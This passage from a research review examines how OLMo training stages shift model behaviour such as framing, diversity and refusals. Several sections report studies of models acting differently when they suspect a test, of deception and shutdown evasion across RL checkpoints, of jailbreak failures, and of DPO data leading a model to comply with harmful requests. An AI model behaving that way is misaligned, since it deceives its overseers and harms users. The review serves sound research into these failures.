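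Finally, wording may drift without any reward for it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that a reward for the final answer alone sets no limit on how far the language of the reasoning can move from human language, while SFT does set one. The proof shows only what the objective permits, because it counts any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls as an RL run, whether or not real training would produce it. Their experiments are more useful for a framing study, because separate RL runs from the same model on the same data developed different linguistic habits. If framing drifts in this way, it should shift in different directions across repeated runs.

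### Following evaluation awareness through training

The best example to follow for tracing a behaviour within the RL stage is a study of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model's reasoning mentions it might be taking a test. Evaluation awareness differs from framing, which concerns how a model chooses between equivalent wordings or responds to them.

The work began with *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (May 2026), by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. They found that models said they might be being tested in roughly 3% to 6% of responses to safety tests, and refused harmful requests more often in those responses. Such remarks were nearly twice as common in OLMo 3.1 Think 32B as in OLMo 3 Think 32B, a checkpoint from about three weeks earlier in the same RL run.

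Other researchers then traced the behaviour through OLMo's training. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 safety prompts, sampled eight responses to each, and used a judge model to detect explicit mentions of a test. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the reasoning traces contained one. The rate was much higher throughout SFT, fell sharply at the DPO checkpoint, and rose again over ten checkpoints between steps 50 and 2,300 of the RL run. The rise was about 1.5-fold on average and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, the most realistic of the five benchmarks.

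The rates on the five benchmarks also tended to rise and fall together from one checkpoint to the next. Sampling noise would not cause this, because the benchmarks contain different prompts. A framing study could run the same check on separate sets of medical, financial and legal items.

The training data may explain the SFT result. On 6,735 safety prompts that the SFT and DPO datasets share, 21% of the SFT answers mentioned a test. In the DPO data, 8% of the chosen answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones did. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the chosen answer is the one mentioning a test in about 84% of the pairs where only one does. By the reasoning given earlier for delta-learning pairs, DPO should have raised the rate of such mentions, but the rate fell sharply.

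The researchers suggest that the model learned from the many chosen answers with no such remark, but that explanation treats DPO as imitation of the chosen answers. They also took the answers from the 7B models' datasets, while the RL checkpoints were 32B. Whatever the explanation, this is another reason not to predict frame drift from the rates in the chosen and rejected answers alone. Even this limited check isn't possible for the RL stage, because Ai2 has not released the answers the model wrote during it.

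The choice of judge also affects the results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared two scoring rubrics on OLMo 3 Think. In about 95% of the cases where the rubrics seriously disagreed, the model was reasoning about a persona or the task and never mentioned evaluation, yet one rubric gave these responses nearly the maximum score. With that rubric, a checkpoint that talked more about its task would appear more aware of being tested.

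### More steps of the same run

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) made a similar comparison between OLMo 3 and 3.1. It tested whether models place more weight on a source with a coherent description of its methods than on one with an incoherent description. The difference in weight was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, 0.53 in OLMo 3 and 0.61 in OLMo 3.1. The paper calls this a monotonic improvement, although the score fell at DPO. The intervals for the last two scores do not overlap, so the extra RL steps probably changed the behaviour. Longer training evidently had little effect on sensitivity to fabricated statistics, which stayed near zero throughout and was only 0.06 in OLMo 3.1.

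Two RL checkpoints may not be enough if a behaviour rises and then falls. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested OLMo 3 7B Think after SFT, after DPO, at 13 points during RL and at the end. They gave it 76 tasks and had GPT-4o judge whether the responses showed behaviour such as deception or evading shutdown. The rate was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO, 46% at RL step 200 and 12% in the final model. Testing only the SFT and final checkpoints would have hidden the rise. They also controlled for "framing", meaning features of the prompt such as a harmful tone.

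The curve is less reliable than the study's design. At SFT, GPT-4o flagged 25% of the responses and agreed with a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 75%. At the final checkpoint, the figures were 11.8% and 88.2%. Both pairs add up to 100%, as they would if Gemini had flagged nothing, and the average gap between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score at both checkpoints. The decline therefore seems to come from GPT-4o's scores alone. The study also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, although the Think models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per response during RL, so many of the scored responses were probably unfinished reasoning. A framing study should let the model finish its reasoning and use a program to score a short final answer.

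### What RL-Zero isolates

RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO, and its mathematics version uses no model judge. If that version has a higher favourable-frame rate than the base model, the cause would have to be an indirect reward, sharpening, longer reasoning or unrewarded drift. Sharpening is less likely here than elsewhere, since Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

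Comparing the mathematics and general-chat versions tests the judge's effect. If favourable framing rises only in the chat version, the judge is the most likely cause. But the two versions also trained on different prompts, and conversation has more opportunities for good news than algebra. The instruction-following version is a useful third case because its prompts ask for ordinary prose but a program scores the answers.

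Even if framing does not change in RL-Zero, RL could still affect it in the main branches by amplifying a habit that the base model lacks but SFT or DPO has taught. Ai2 ran a useful experiment for checking this when it applied 1,000 steps of RL to the 7B Think SFT model without DPO, but that model does not appear in its list of releases.

Ai2 found that simple prompts worked much better than the usual chat templates when RL began from the base model, and it wrote a different simple prompt for each domain. The plain-text format therefore suits every RL-Zero version as well as the base model.

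Ai2 also trained the base model with random rewards. Benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, which suggests that the gains from RL with real rewards did not come from recalling test answers seen in pretraining. Repeating this run and adding a framing test would show how much the wording changes when the reward carries no information.

### A code run step by step

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed the code version of RL-Zero over 2,400 steps, using five checkpoints from the run. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, inserted distracting text and then asked for one name's task. The model's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%. With 300 trials, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points if the trials are independent, so the drop is only just distinguishable from chance.

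The result still matters for a framing study because the hospital-record test also requires a model to retrieve facts from its prompt. If RL on code weakens that ability, a later checkpoint may report the wrong figure more often. Tracking errors and wording at each step would show whether they change together. A series of steps can also show which change came first. For instance, if reasoning grows longer only after framing has changed, longer reasoning can't have caused the change in framing.

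Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the correct task from the model's internal activations. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86% to 71% over the RL run. When they retrained the probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79%, about half as much. A researcher who finds an internal direction for favourable wording at one checkpoint should therefore re-estimate it at the next before reporting that it has weakened.

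### A protocol for OLMo 3

The tests should run in this order, starting with one that needs no OLMo checkpoint:

1. Give Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off and Ai2's published judge prompts, both summaries of each hospital record. This predicts the direction in which the judge would push.
2. Test the 7B Instruct DPO and final RL checkpoints on all the framing items, after confirming that one started from the other.
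3. Test 7B Think after DPO, at RL steps 50, 200, 450, 800 and 1,375, and at the end, with full and empty traces.
4. Test the 7B base model and the mathematics, code, instruction-following and general-chat versions of RL-Zero in plain text.
5. If framing changes in the 7B models, test 32B Think after DPO, at several RL steps, and in the OLMo 3 and 3.1 releases (steps 750 and 2,300).

| Explanation | Result that would point to it |
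|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | In 7B Think, the rise disappears with empty traces, and longer traces lead to more favourable summaries at the same checkpoint |
| Sharper outputs | From DPO to final RL, $k$ is above 1 and $a$ is close to 0 |
| Loss of earlier training | The rate returns towards its value before DPO, other DPO habits weaken, and RL-Zero shows no rise |
| Model judge | Qwen3-32B scores favourable summaries higher, and the rate rises in general-chat RL-Zero but not in the versions scored by programs |
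| Indirect reward | The rate rises in mathematics or code RL-Zero, and upbeat answers to the training prompts are more often correct |
| Unrewarded drift | No reward gap appears, and the rate moves in different directions in different runs |

The last row needs repeated runs with the same data and different random seeds, because the released RL-Zero versions differ in their prompts and rewards. The mathematics version would take the least compute to repeat, because it has only about 13,300 training prompts and doesn't require hosting a judge model.

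## What a difference between two checkpoints does and does not identify

The claim that a training stage raised a model's favourable-frame rate is causal. It compares the model after the stage with the same model as it would have been without the stage. In medicine, half of this comparison is always missing, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated. A released lineage includes both halves, since the checkpoint from before the stage is the untreated model. The difference between the two checkpoints therefore has a clear causal meaning, though a narrower one than readers might assume.

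### Two potential outcomes

Let $M(c, o, \mathcal{D}, h, z)$ be the value of some framing measure after training checkpoint $c$ with objective $o$ on data $\mathcal{D}$, using settings $h$ (such as the learning rate) and random seed $z$. Statisticians call such values *potential outcomes*, one for each thing the developer could have done. If $M(c)$ is the value for the checkpoint left as it was, the contrast for a DPO stage is

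$$\Delta M = M(c, \text{DPO}, \mathcal{D}, h, z) - M(c)$$

Anyone can measure the rate of favourable wording at both checkpoints. Suppose OLMo 3 7B Instruct used the favourable wording in 50% of its one-sided summaries after SFT and in 60% after DPO. Then, apart from sampling error, Ai2's DPO stage raised the rate by 10 percentage points, given the model's earlier training.

Most people want to know something else. The effect of DPO as an algorithm, compared with imitating the chosen answers, would be

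$$M(c, \text{DPO}, \mathcal{D}, h, z) - M(c, \text{SFT}, \mathcal{D}, h, z)$$

Measuring a third quantity, the effect of human preferences, would require comparing DPO with labels from people to DPO on the same answers with labels from a source unaffected by wording. The release contains neither of the models needed for this comparison, and only one of the two needed for the second. There is also no reason to expect the algorithm to have a single effect. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on the delta-learning pairs, training with the same algorithm on the same answers made the model less sycophantic instead of more.

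The measure also depends on the prompt, so both checkpoints must be given the same one. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study of the variety of OLMo 2 7B's answers, gives the base model plain prompts and the later checkpoints their chat templates, so its first comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt format. Laubrock separated these effects when he tested how well models distinguish human writing from AI writing. He scored them with $d'$, which is 0 at chance and rises with accuracy. On textbook summaries, the base Gemma 3 12B scored 1.64 with a plain prompt. The finished model scored 0.68 with the plain prompt and 0.27 with its chat template, so the template accounted for nearly a third of the drop from 1.64 to 0.27.

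### Everything changes at once

In the released pipelines, every change of objective also comes with new data and new settings. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the OLMo 2 models, the developers tuned the learning rate separately for SFT and DPO. They also built separate preference datasets for the 7B and 13B models, sampling some of the answers from development versions of the SFT models.

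Any of these details could change framing. Suppose that the development models tended to write "90% survive" in their longer answers and that the judge preferred longer answers. The favourable-frame rate would then rise during DPO even if the judge did not prefer favourable framing, and it would not have risen if the paired answers had been equal in length. *I've Seen How This Goes* faces the same problem when it predicts that OLMo 2 7B's answers will vary less after DPO than after SFT because preference data favour typical answers. A drop in variety would fit that explanation, but it would fit a different learning rate or a different source of answers equally well.

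Results from two sizes of OLMo 2 show how easily a stage can get the wrong share of the blame. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured variety with the *branching factor*,

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers and $N$ their length in tokens. It is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, so a model that always wavers evenly between two has a branching factor of 2. These are the reductions on a story-writing task:

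| Model | Reduction at SFT | Reduction at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

A researcher who studied only the 7B model would conclude that SFT causes most of the narrowing, while one who studied only the 13B model would conclude that DPO does. Ai2 used the same SFT mixture for both sizes, so the SFT data can't explain the reversal, but model size, the settings or the separately sampled preference data could. Yang, Li and Holtzman conclude that a stage's effect depends on the recipe and the scale, but they had one run of each model, so part of the reversal may be chance.

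They also tested a pipeline from outside Ai2 that has alternative versions of the preference stage. SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO (the reinforcement-learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF) each then cut it to about 2.2. Comparing two runs from one SFT model comes much closer to comparing objectives than comparing two consecutive checkpoints does, though the runs may still differ in data and settings. A variant of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers preserved more of the variety.

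The branching factor can't replace a measure of framing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) points out that the branching factor doesn't account for whether two strings of tokens mean the same thing. It also doesn't show which string the model is more likely to produce. A model that always writes "90% survive" could have the same branching factor as one that always writes "10% die".

### Habits inherited from teachers

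SFT can pass on wording that the teacher models learned in their own preference training. Comparing checkpoints from different training stages can then suggest the wrong cause.

Suppose a teacher used the favourable wording half the time before its preference training and 88% of the time afterwards, as in the earlier example of raters with a 55% preference. A student that starts at 50% and learns to match this teacher will also reach 88%. If it then goes through a preference stage with equally biased raters, it could reach 98%. Raters' preferences would have caused the entire 48-point rise, but most of their influence would have reached the student during SFT, through another company's model. Because the stage contrasts would be 38 points for SFT and 10 for DPO, a reader could naturally but mistakenly conclude that SFT itself was mostly responsible.

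Testing the teacher would show whether it has the habit, but not how it acquired it. Finding that out would require the teacher's earlier checkpoints, which are not public for commercial models such as GPT-4.1. The habit could also come from human writing. Hospital leaflets may well give survival rates more often than death rates, in which case a teacher could have learned the habit in pretraining.

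### The same stage after a different history

A stage contrast is defined partly by its starting checkpoint $c$, and changing $c$ can change the result completely. The diversity study of 13 OLMo 3 7B checkpoints by Karouzos and colleagues shows this in the Think and Instruct branches. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

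| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both SFT figures are measured from the base model, but Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Measured from that checkpoint, Instruct SFT raised variety by 24 points. Only this increase is the effect of the Instruct SFT stage. The comparison with the base model shows a large loss because it includes the earlier loss from Think SFT.

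Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of variety in the Think branch to the similarity of its training answers, which came from only two teachers. They suggest that DPO then removed little variety because little was left. That is plausible, but the branches' preference data also differed, since Instruct's included GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs that Think's lacked. They write cautiously that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data, although in the abstract they make the stronger claim that the data determine it. Varying the number of teachers directly would settle the question, but they leave that to future work.

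Framing rates have a similar limit, because the same training effect barely changes a rate that is already close to 100%. Reporting the change in log-odds removes this problem, but the effect itself may still depend on the model's earlier training.

Their measure would also miss most changes in framing, because two wordings of the same survival rate have nearly the same meaning. Over post-training as a whole, the answers often converged in meaning while their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so. The branches are useful here for their structure, but not for predicting where framing will change.

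Some differences in earlier training show up only after a later stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a model that differed only in the last part of their pretraining data. After SFT, the six scored within a few points of one another on refusing harmful requests, general ability and instruction following. After all six then went through the same DPO recipe, the version whose final pretraining data concerned safety refused significantly more often than four of the other five.

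The $F$ statistic, which compares the differences between versions with the variation within them, rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after DPO. A value near 1 would mean no difference, so the versions may already have differed a little after SFT. The comparison after DPO uses a single seed, so the size of the divergence is uncertain.

Framing could work the same way. Two models might give identical advice after SFT, but only the one trained on many patient leaflets at the end of pretraining might drift towards emphasising good news during DPO. Comparing that model's checkpoints before and after DPO would correctly locate the drift at that stage, but could not show that the same stage would have left the other model unchanged.

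### Habits the model cannot yet show

A change at SFT may also mean that the model has become able to express information it already had. Laubrock gives an example using negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model he tested, a probe could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered as if they lacked this information, and post-training corrected their answers. Someone comparing only the answers would conclude that these models learned about negation during post-training.

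In the framing test, a base model might favour good news but respond to a hospital record by inventing another record instead of summarising it. If 80% of its summaries are favourable after SFT, there is no base rate to compare that with, so comparing the two checkpoints' outputs can't show whether SFT taught the preference or only made it visible. Comparing the base model's log-odds for two fixed summaries helps, because the model doesn't have to write one.

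A probe would be less informative. In Laubrock's authorship task, simple word counts separated human from AI text at least as well as the probes did. A probe that separates "60 are alive" from "40 are dead" would likewise show only that the sentences contain different words, not that the model prefers either.

Even when SFT teaches a habit, a small part of the data may be responsible. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. The added examples made the model better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook texts, but reversed its judgments of chat messages, where it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like. Evidently, the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat.

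A small collection of medical texts could similarly make a model more favourable about operations and less favourable about investments, and the average might not show either change. However, the added examples made up 9% of Laubrock's training data, and the same share of OLMo 3's Instruct SFT data would be nearly 200,000 examples.

### One run of one recipe

The seed $z$ sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A released lineage normally contains one run of each stage, so it does not show how much the result would vary with another seed.

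In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured that variation for refusals. They pretrained three models with different seeds on each of 25 datasets, then applied the same SFT and DPO to each model under two further seeds, producing 150 models of 1 billion parameters. Each model gave 20 answers to each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around its safety training, and a classifier recorded how often it failed to refuse.

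The first question was whether two models fail on the same prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the correlation between two models' results was 0.984 when only the post-training seed differed, 0.811 when the pretraining seed also differed, and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed as well. Repeating one pretraining run from its original seed did not reproduce the model either (the correlation was only 0.844), because small differences in hardware arithmetic are enough to change the course of training.

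If framing behaves like refusal, repeating Ai2's post-training would produce a model sensitive to much the same scenarios, but repeating pretraining would change many of them. A list of the scenarios in which OLMo 3 7B changes its advice would then describe that particular base model more than its training data.

The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the particular base model 32% and the post-training seed 19%, all with wide intervals. One model's rate estimated the average for its pretraining dataset with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. This was nearly as large as the standard deviation of the averages across the 25 datasets, 3.5 points, so comparing two datasets using one model from each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

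A stage contrast is less exposed than this, since both checkpoints share a base model. The contribution of the post-training seed remains. The figures above put it at very roughly 2 points for SFT and DPO together. That is an estimate for refusals in small models, but it gives a sense of scale. With $n$ scenarios and $m$ independent runs of a stage, the standard error of its average effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m}}$$

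where $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is the spread of the drift across scenarios and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ its spread across runs. Suppose that a study has enough scenarios to bring the first part down to 1 point, while $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 2 points. The 95% interval for the drift between the two released checkpoints is about ±2 points. For the effect that the recipe would have on average over many runs, it is ±4.4. Adding scenarios can't bring the second interval below ±3.9, because $m$ is still 1. Repeating every stage would help, but pretraining is expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a set of 7B runs that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

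The result of a single run also depends on when training stops. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a warm-up on artificial data improves a model's grammar. In one 500-million-parameter configuration, the warm-up led by 2.93 points at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training, the difference was −0.28, and only two of the six favoured the warm-up. A framing score from the last step of a DPO run could be just as unrepresentative, and developers don't choose that step at random.

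Conclusions about post-training in general depend on which lineages a study includes. In Naboulsi's study of invented citations, one registered test comparing base and post-trained models was not significant with 12 checkpoints but was clearly significant with 15. The effect of a prompt that called for citations also varied among the base models. It lowered the rate of invented citations in OLMo 2 13B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with the largest drop from 23.0% to 0.2%. In Qwen2.5 72B, it raised the rate from 47.8% to 71.7%, and the rate also rose in the post-trained models. A researcher who studied only the first three would conclude that post-training created this increase, although the Qwen base model already showed it.

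The table applies these limits to two hypothetical results. In the first, the favourable-frame rate of OLMo 3 7B Instruct rises clearly between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the prompts are identical, and the link between the checkpoints is confirmed. In the second, the rate rises at Instruct SFT instead.

| Result | Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise at DPO | The DPO checkpoint favours good news more than the SFT checkpoint does | Yes | This is what the test measures |
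| Rise at DPO | Ai2's DPO stage raised the rate in this model | Yes | The SFT checkpoint is the model without the stage |
| Rise at DPO | Running the stage again would raise the rate | Weak | One run gives no estimate of variation between seeds |
| Rise at DPO | The same preference data would raise the rate in another model | Weak | The effect may depend on earlier training |
| Rise at DPO | DPO as an algorithm favours good news | No | The data and settings changed with the objective |
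| Rise at DPO | Human preferences caused the rise | No | The labels came from models or from which teacher wrote the answer |
| Rise at SFT | OLMo 3's own preference stage did not cause this rise | Yes | The rise came before that stage |
| Rise at SFT | SFT taught the model to prefer good news | Weak | The base model may have had the preference without being able to show it |
| Rise at SFT | Preference training played no part | No | The teachers may have learned the habit from their own preference training |

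## Experiments that separate the objective from the data

The released checkpoints do not include an OLMo model trained to imitate the chosen answers instead of being trained with DPO, but anyone with enough computing power can train one, because Ai2 publishes the starting checkpoint, the data and the code. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 (2026) that this openness let his team change one part of the pipeline and measure the effect against the official checkpoints.

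The first run should repeat the released stage with its original data and settings to check whether the code reproduces the official checkpoint. Later runs can change the data or the objective while everything else stays the same. Blank and colleagues reversed preference labels, and Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data, both under a fixed objective. A more recent study varied both the data and the objective.

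### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey opinions. They took questions from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center polls, and kept those on which two groups' majority answers differ. This left 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They held out some questions and wrote 25 rewordings of each remaining one for training. For each attribute, they built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

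Three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) were then trained along five paths. Every path began with SFT, which taught the model to answer with an option number. One path ended there, and the others continued with DPO alone, GRPO alone, DPO followed by GRPO, or GRPO followed by DPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled answer relative to its group, as OLMo 3's RL stage does. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data, so any imbalance in the result came almost entirely from the final stage.

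If a model agrees with the first group's majority on $n_1$ questions and with the second group's on $n_2$, its agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. Amplification is how much further this score is from 0.5 than the first group's share of the training answers is. For example, if Democrats supplied 70% of the answers and the model's agreement score with them was 0.85, the amplification would be 0.15.

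All five paths amplified the imbalance on reworded training questions. On held-out questions, the models still favoured the group with more answers in the training data, but the imbalance was smaller than in the data. A hospital record absent from the training data is more like the held-out questions, so a framing study shouldn't assume it will find amplification. Training and testing with written reasoning also brought the agreement scores close to the shares in the data.

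The training path affected amplification more than the choice of model or attribute did. Amplification was weakest on the two paths ending in GRPO, especially the one that included DPO first, and stronger after SFT alone or on paths ending in DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO gets little training signal when most of the sampled answers are the same, and that a preceding DPO stage makes this more likely. If so, the weak amplification does not show that GRPO's objective is neutral. With a reward for matching the training answer and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best strategy would be to give the majority answer every time.

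The strong amplification after SFT is harder to explain, because at its optimum SFT reproduces the shares in its data. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so it doesn't come only from counting the most probable option. That method can create some amplification, because it treats a model that gives an option 60% probability as always choosing it. It is therefore only approximately true that SFT copies the shares in its data while DPO amplifies them.

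#### Undoing a preference

The contrast was clearer when the researchers tried to remove a preference. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version on each of the 11 mixtures. In a second round of SFT, a mixture between 40% and 60% was enough to bring every version to equal agreement. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they started, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. On paths that included GRPO, some versions stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture.

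The difference between SFT and DPO is what their objectives predict. Let $\lambda$ be a model's starting log-odds for one of two answers. At the DPO optimum, the model gives both answers equally often if raters prefer the first with probability

$$w = \sigma(-\beta\lambda)$$

When preference labels are balanced, a model ends at even odds between two answers only if it started there. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a model starts out giving one answer 90% of the time, the other answer must win 55% of comparisons to bring it to even odds. If it starts at 99%, the other answer must win 61%. So if SFT has taught a model to write "90% survive", balanced preference pairs would probably not undo the habit, but a further round of SFT on balanced answers might.

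Models with equal scores can also differ in how easily their answers change, depending on their earlier training. Among the versions trained in two stages that ended up agreeing with Democrats, some had already leaned that way after the first stage, while others had leaned Republican. Partly reversing the final stage's changes to the weights flipped 1% of answers in the versions that had leaned Democratic and 59% in those that had leaned Republican. Two models with the same favourable-frame rate could likewise respond differently to further training.

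The preferences also spread through data that did not mention them. Liu and colleagues had opinionated versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer 5,000 questions from each of three task datasets, including school mathematics, and trained smaller student models on the answers. The students leaned towards their teachers' opinions in every combination of training path, attribute, dataset and student model.

### The same pairs under three algorithms

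Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, also varied the algorithm and the data separately. They used 550 questions to track whether Llama 3 and Qwen3 models' answers on topics such as immigration were supportive, opposed or neutral, as judged by GPT-4o. SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers about immigration by 38 points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

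Training on standard preference data then changed the model's positions, mostly by less than SFT had. Bhatia and colleagues call this drift minimal, but some of the changes were large. On climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 points under SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, but by only 1 point under DPO. The researchers suspected that the preference pairs did little to change the model's positions because the chosen and rejected answers took similar ones.

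To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained models on these pairs first with the supporting answer marked as chosen, then with the labels reversed. When the supporting answers were chosen, Llama 3 3B's support on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and 0 under PPO. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main position. DPO can therefore change a model's positions substantially when the two answers in each pair disagree, and its small effect on standard data is partly due to what the standard pairs contain.

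The ranking of the three algorithms is less certain, because each has its own settings. PPO changed the model more when the penalty for moving away from the SFT model was weaker. Under DPO, a smaller $\beta$ produced less drift, probably because it also weakened the training signal and these runs stopped well short of the optimum. If a study compares SFT with DPO at only one setting of each, a difference between them could therefore come from the settings rather than the objective.

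### Making the missing checkpoints

Retraining can also provide checkpoints from partway through a training stage. For *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on the data for OLMo 2 1B, because Ai2 had not released checkpoints from within OLMo 2's SFT and DPO stages. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps during SFT and every 250 during DPO. On four A100 GPUs, SFT took 24 hours and DPO took 6. They skipped RL, which they estimated would take 344 hours.

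Wangsajaya and colleagues studied what makes a model rely on a passage supplied with a question. During SFT, models increasingly relied on passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. During DPO, these tendencies faded in the retrained 1B model, but the preference for similar wording grew in Tülu 3 8B. The researchers attribute this to the preference data. The chosen answers overlapped more with the question than the rejected ones did, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the Tülu 3 pairs but by only 0.008 in the OLMo 2 1B pairs.

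This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two datasets and two models of different sizes. Averages over preference data can also mislead. The rejected Tülu 3 answers averaged −166 on a readability scale where ordinary prose scores between 0 and 100, probably because of a few very strange texts. Similar outliers could distort counts of favourable phrases in preference data, so they are worth checking for.

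The retrained series shows how OLMo 2's data affect a Llama model, which may not be how they affected OLMo. A framing study could retrain OLMo 2 1B and compare the final checkpoint with the official one. If their results agreed, the checkpoints saved during retraining would be a reasonable substitute for the missing ones.

### Tracing a change to individual pairs

Another approach is to keep DPO and change only the pairs that seem responsible for a behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applied this approach to a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model almost always refused harmful requests, but after DPO it complied with about 7% of those that ended with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

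They searched for the cause in the model's internal activations. Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be the average activation at one layer of the SFT checkpoint while it reads answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For 150 prompts that triggered the fault, they subtracted the activations for the SFT model's answer from those for the DPO model's answer, and averaged the differences to get a vector $v$. They then scored each of the 378,341 preference pairs by

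$$s = \cos\big(v,\; \bar a(x,y_c)-\bar a(x,y_r)\big)$$

A high score means moving from the rejected to the chosen answer resembles the change DPO made in the model. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then removed the top 30,000 pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the same work, states that the baseline was also a new run on the unmodified data.

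| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Labels swapped on 30,000 pairs | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Xiao and Aranguri report that removing pairs chosen by rank reduced harmful answers by 63% compared with the baseline, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78%. The second figure is less impressive because swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers by about a third. Compared with the same change to random pairs, the reductions were 57% and 67%. These are still large, and they are good evidence that the ranking found pairs that contributed to the fault. Swapping labels also lowered the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the researchers chose the pairs by rank or at random.

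The controls also give an idea of how much results vary between training runs. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%. The published intervals of about ±0.5 points cover variation between prompts but not between training runs.

A further test dropped every pair with an answer from any of four over-represented source models. Four ranking methods each picked a different set of four models, and dropping the pairs for each set reduced the fault by between 57% and 85%. Since every set reduced the fault, a control that drops the pairs for four random models would be needed to show how much the choice of models matters.

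Ranking the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost about $30, so the same search for framing would be cheap. The vector could come from fixed favourable and unfavourable summaries of the same hospital records, including the mirrored ones. But the method may fail if the influence is spread thinly across many pairs, as it seems to be for sycophancy in OLMo 3.

#### Predicting the change before training

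Some pairs will always rank highest, even in a dataset with no overall effect on framing, so researchers have to consider the whole dataset to predict the direction of a change. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels did this for the DPO stage of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. They measured how closely the difference in activations between chosen and rejected answers aligned with directions representing various values. From this, without training a model, they predicted which values would rise or fall relative to the others. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74.

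Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often, so their method may have detected only that. A direction for favourable framing could similarly represent a cheerful tone or longer answers instead. A fairer test would use separate predictions for framing, neutral paraphrases and length, and compare each with its own outcome after training.

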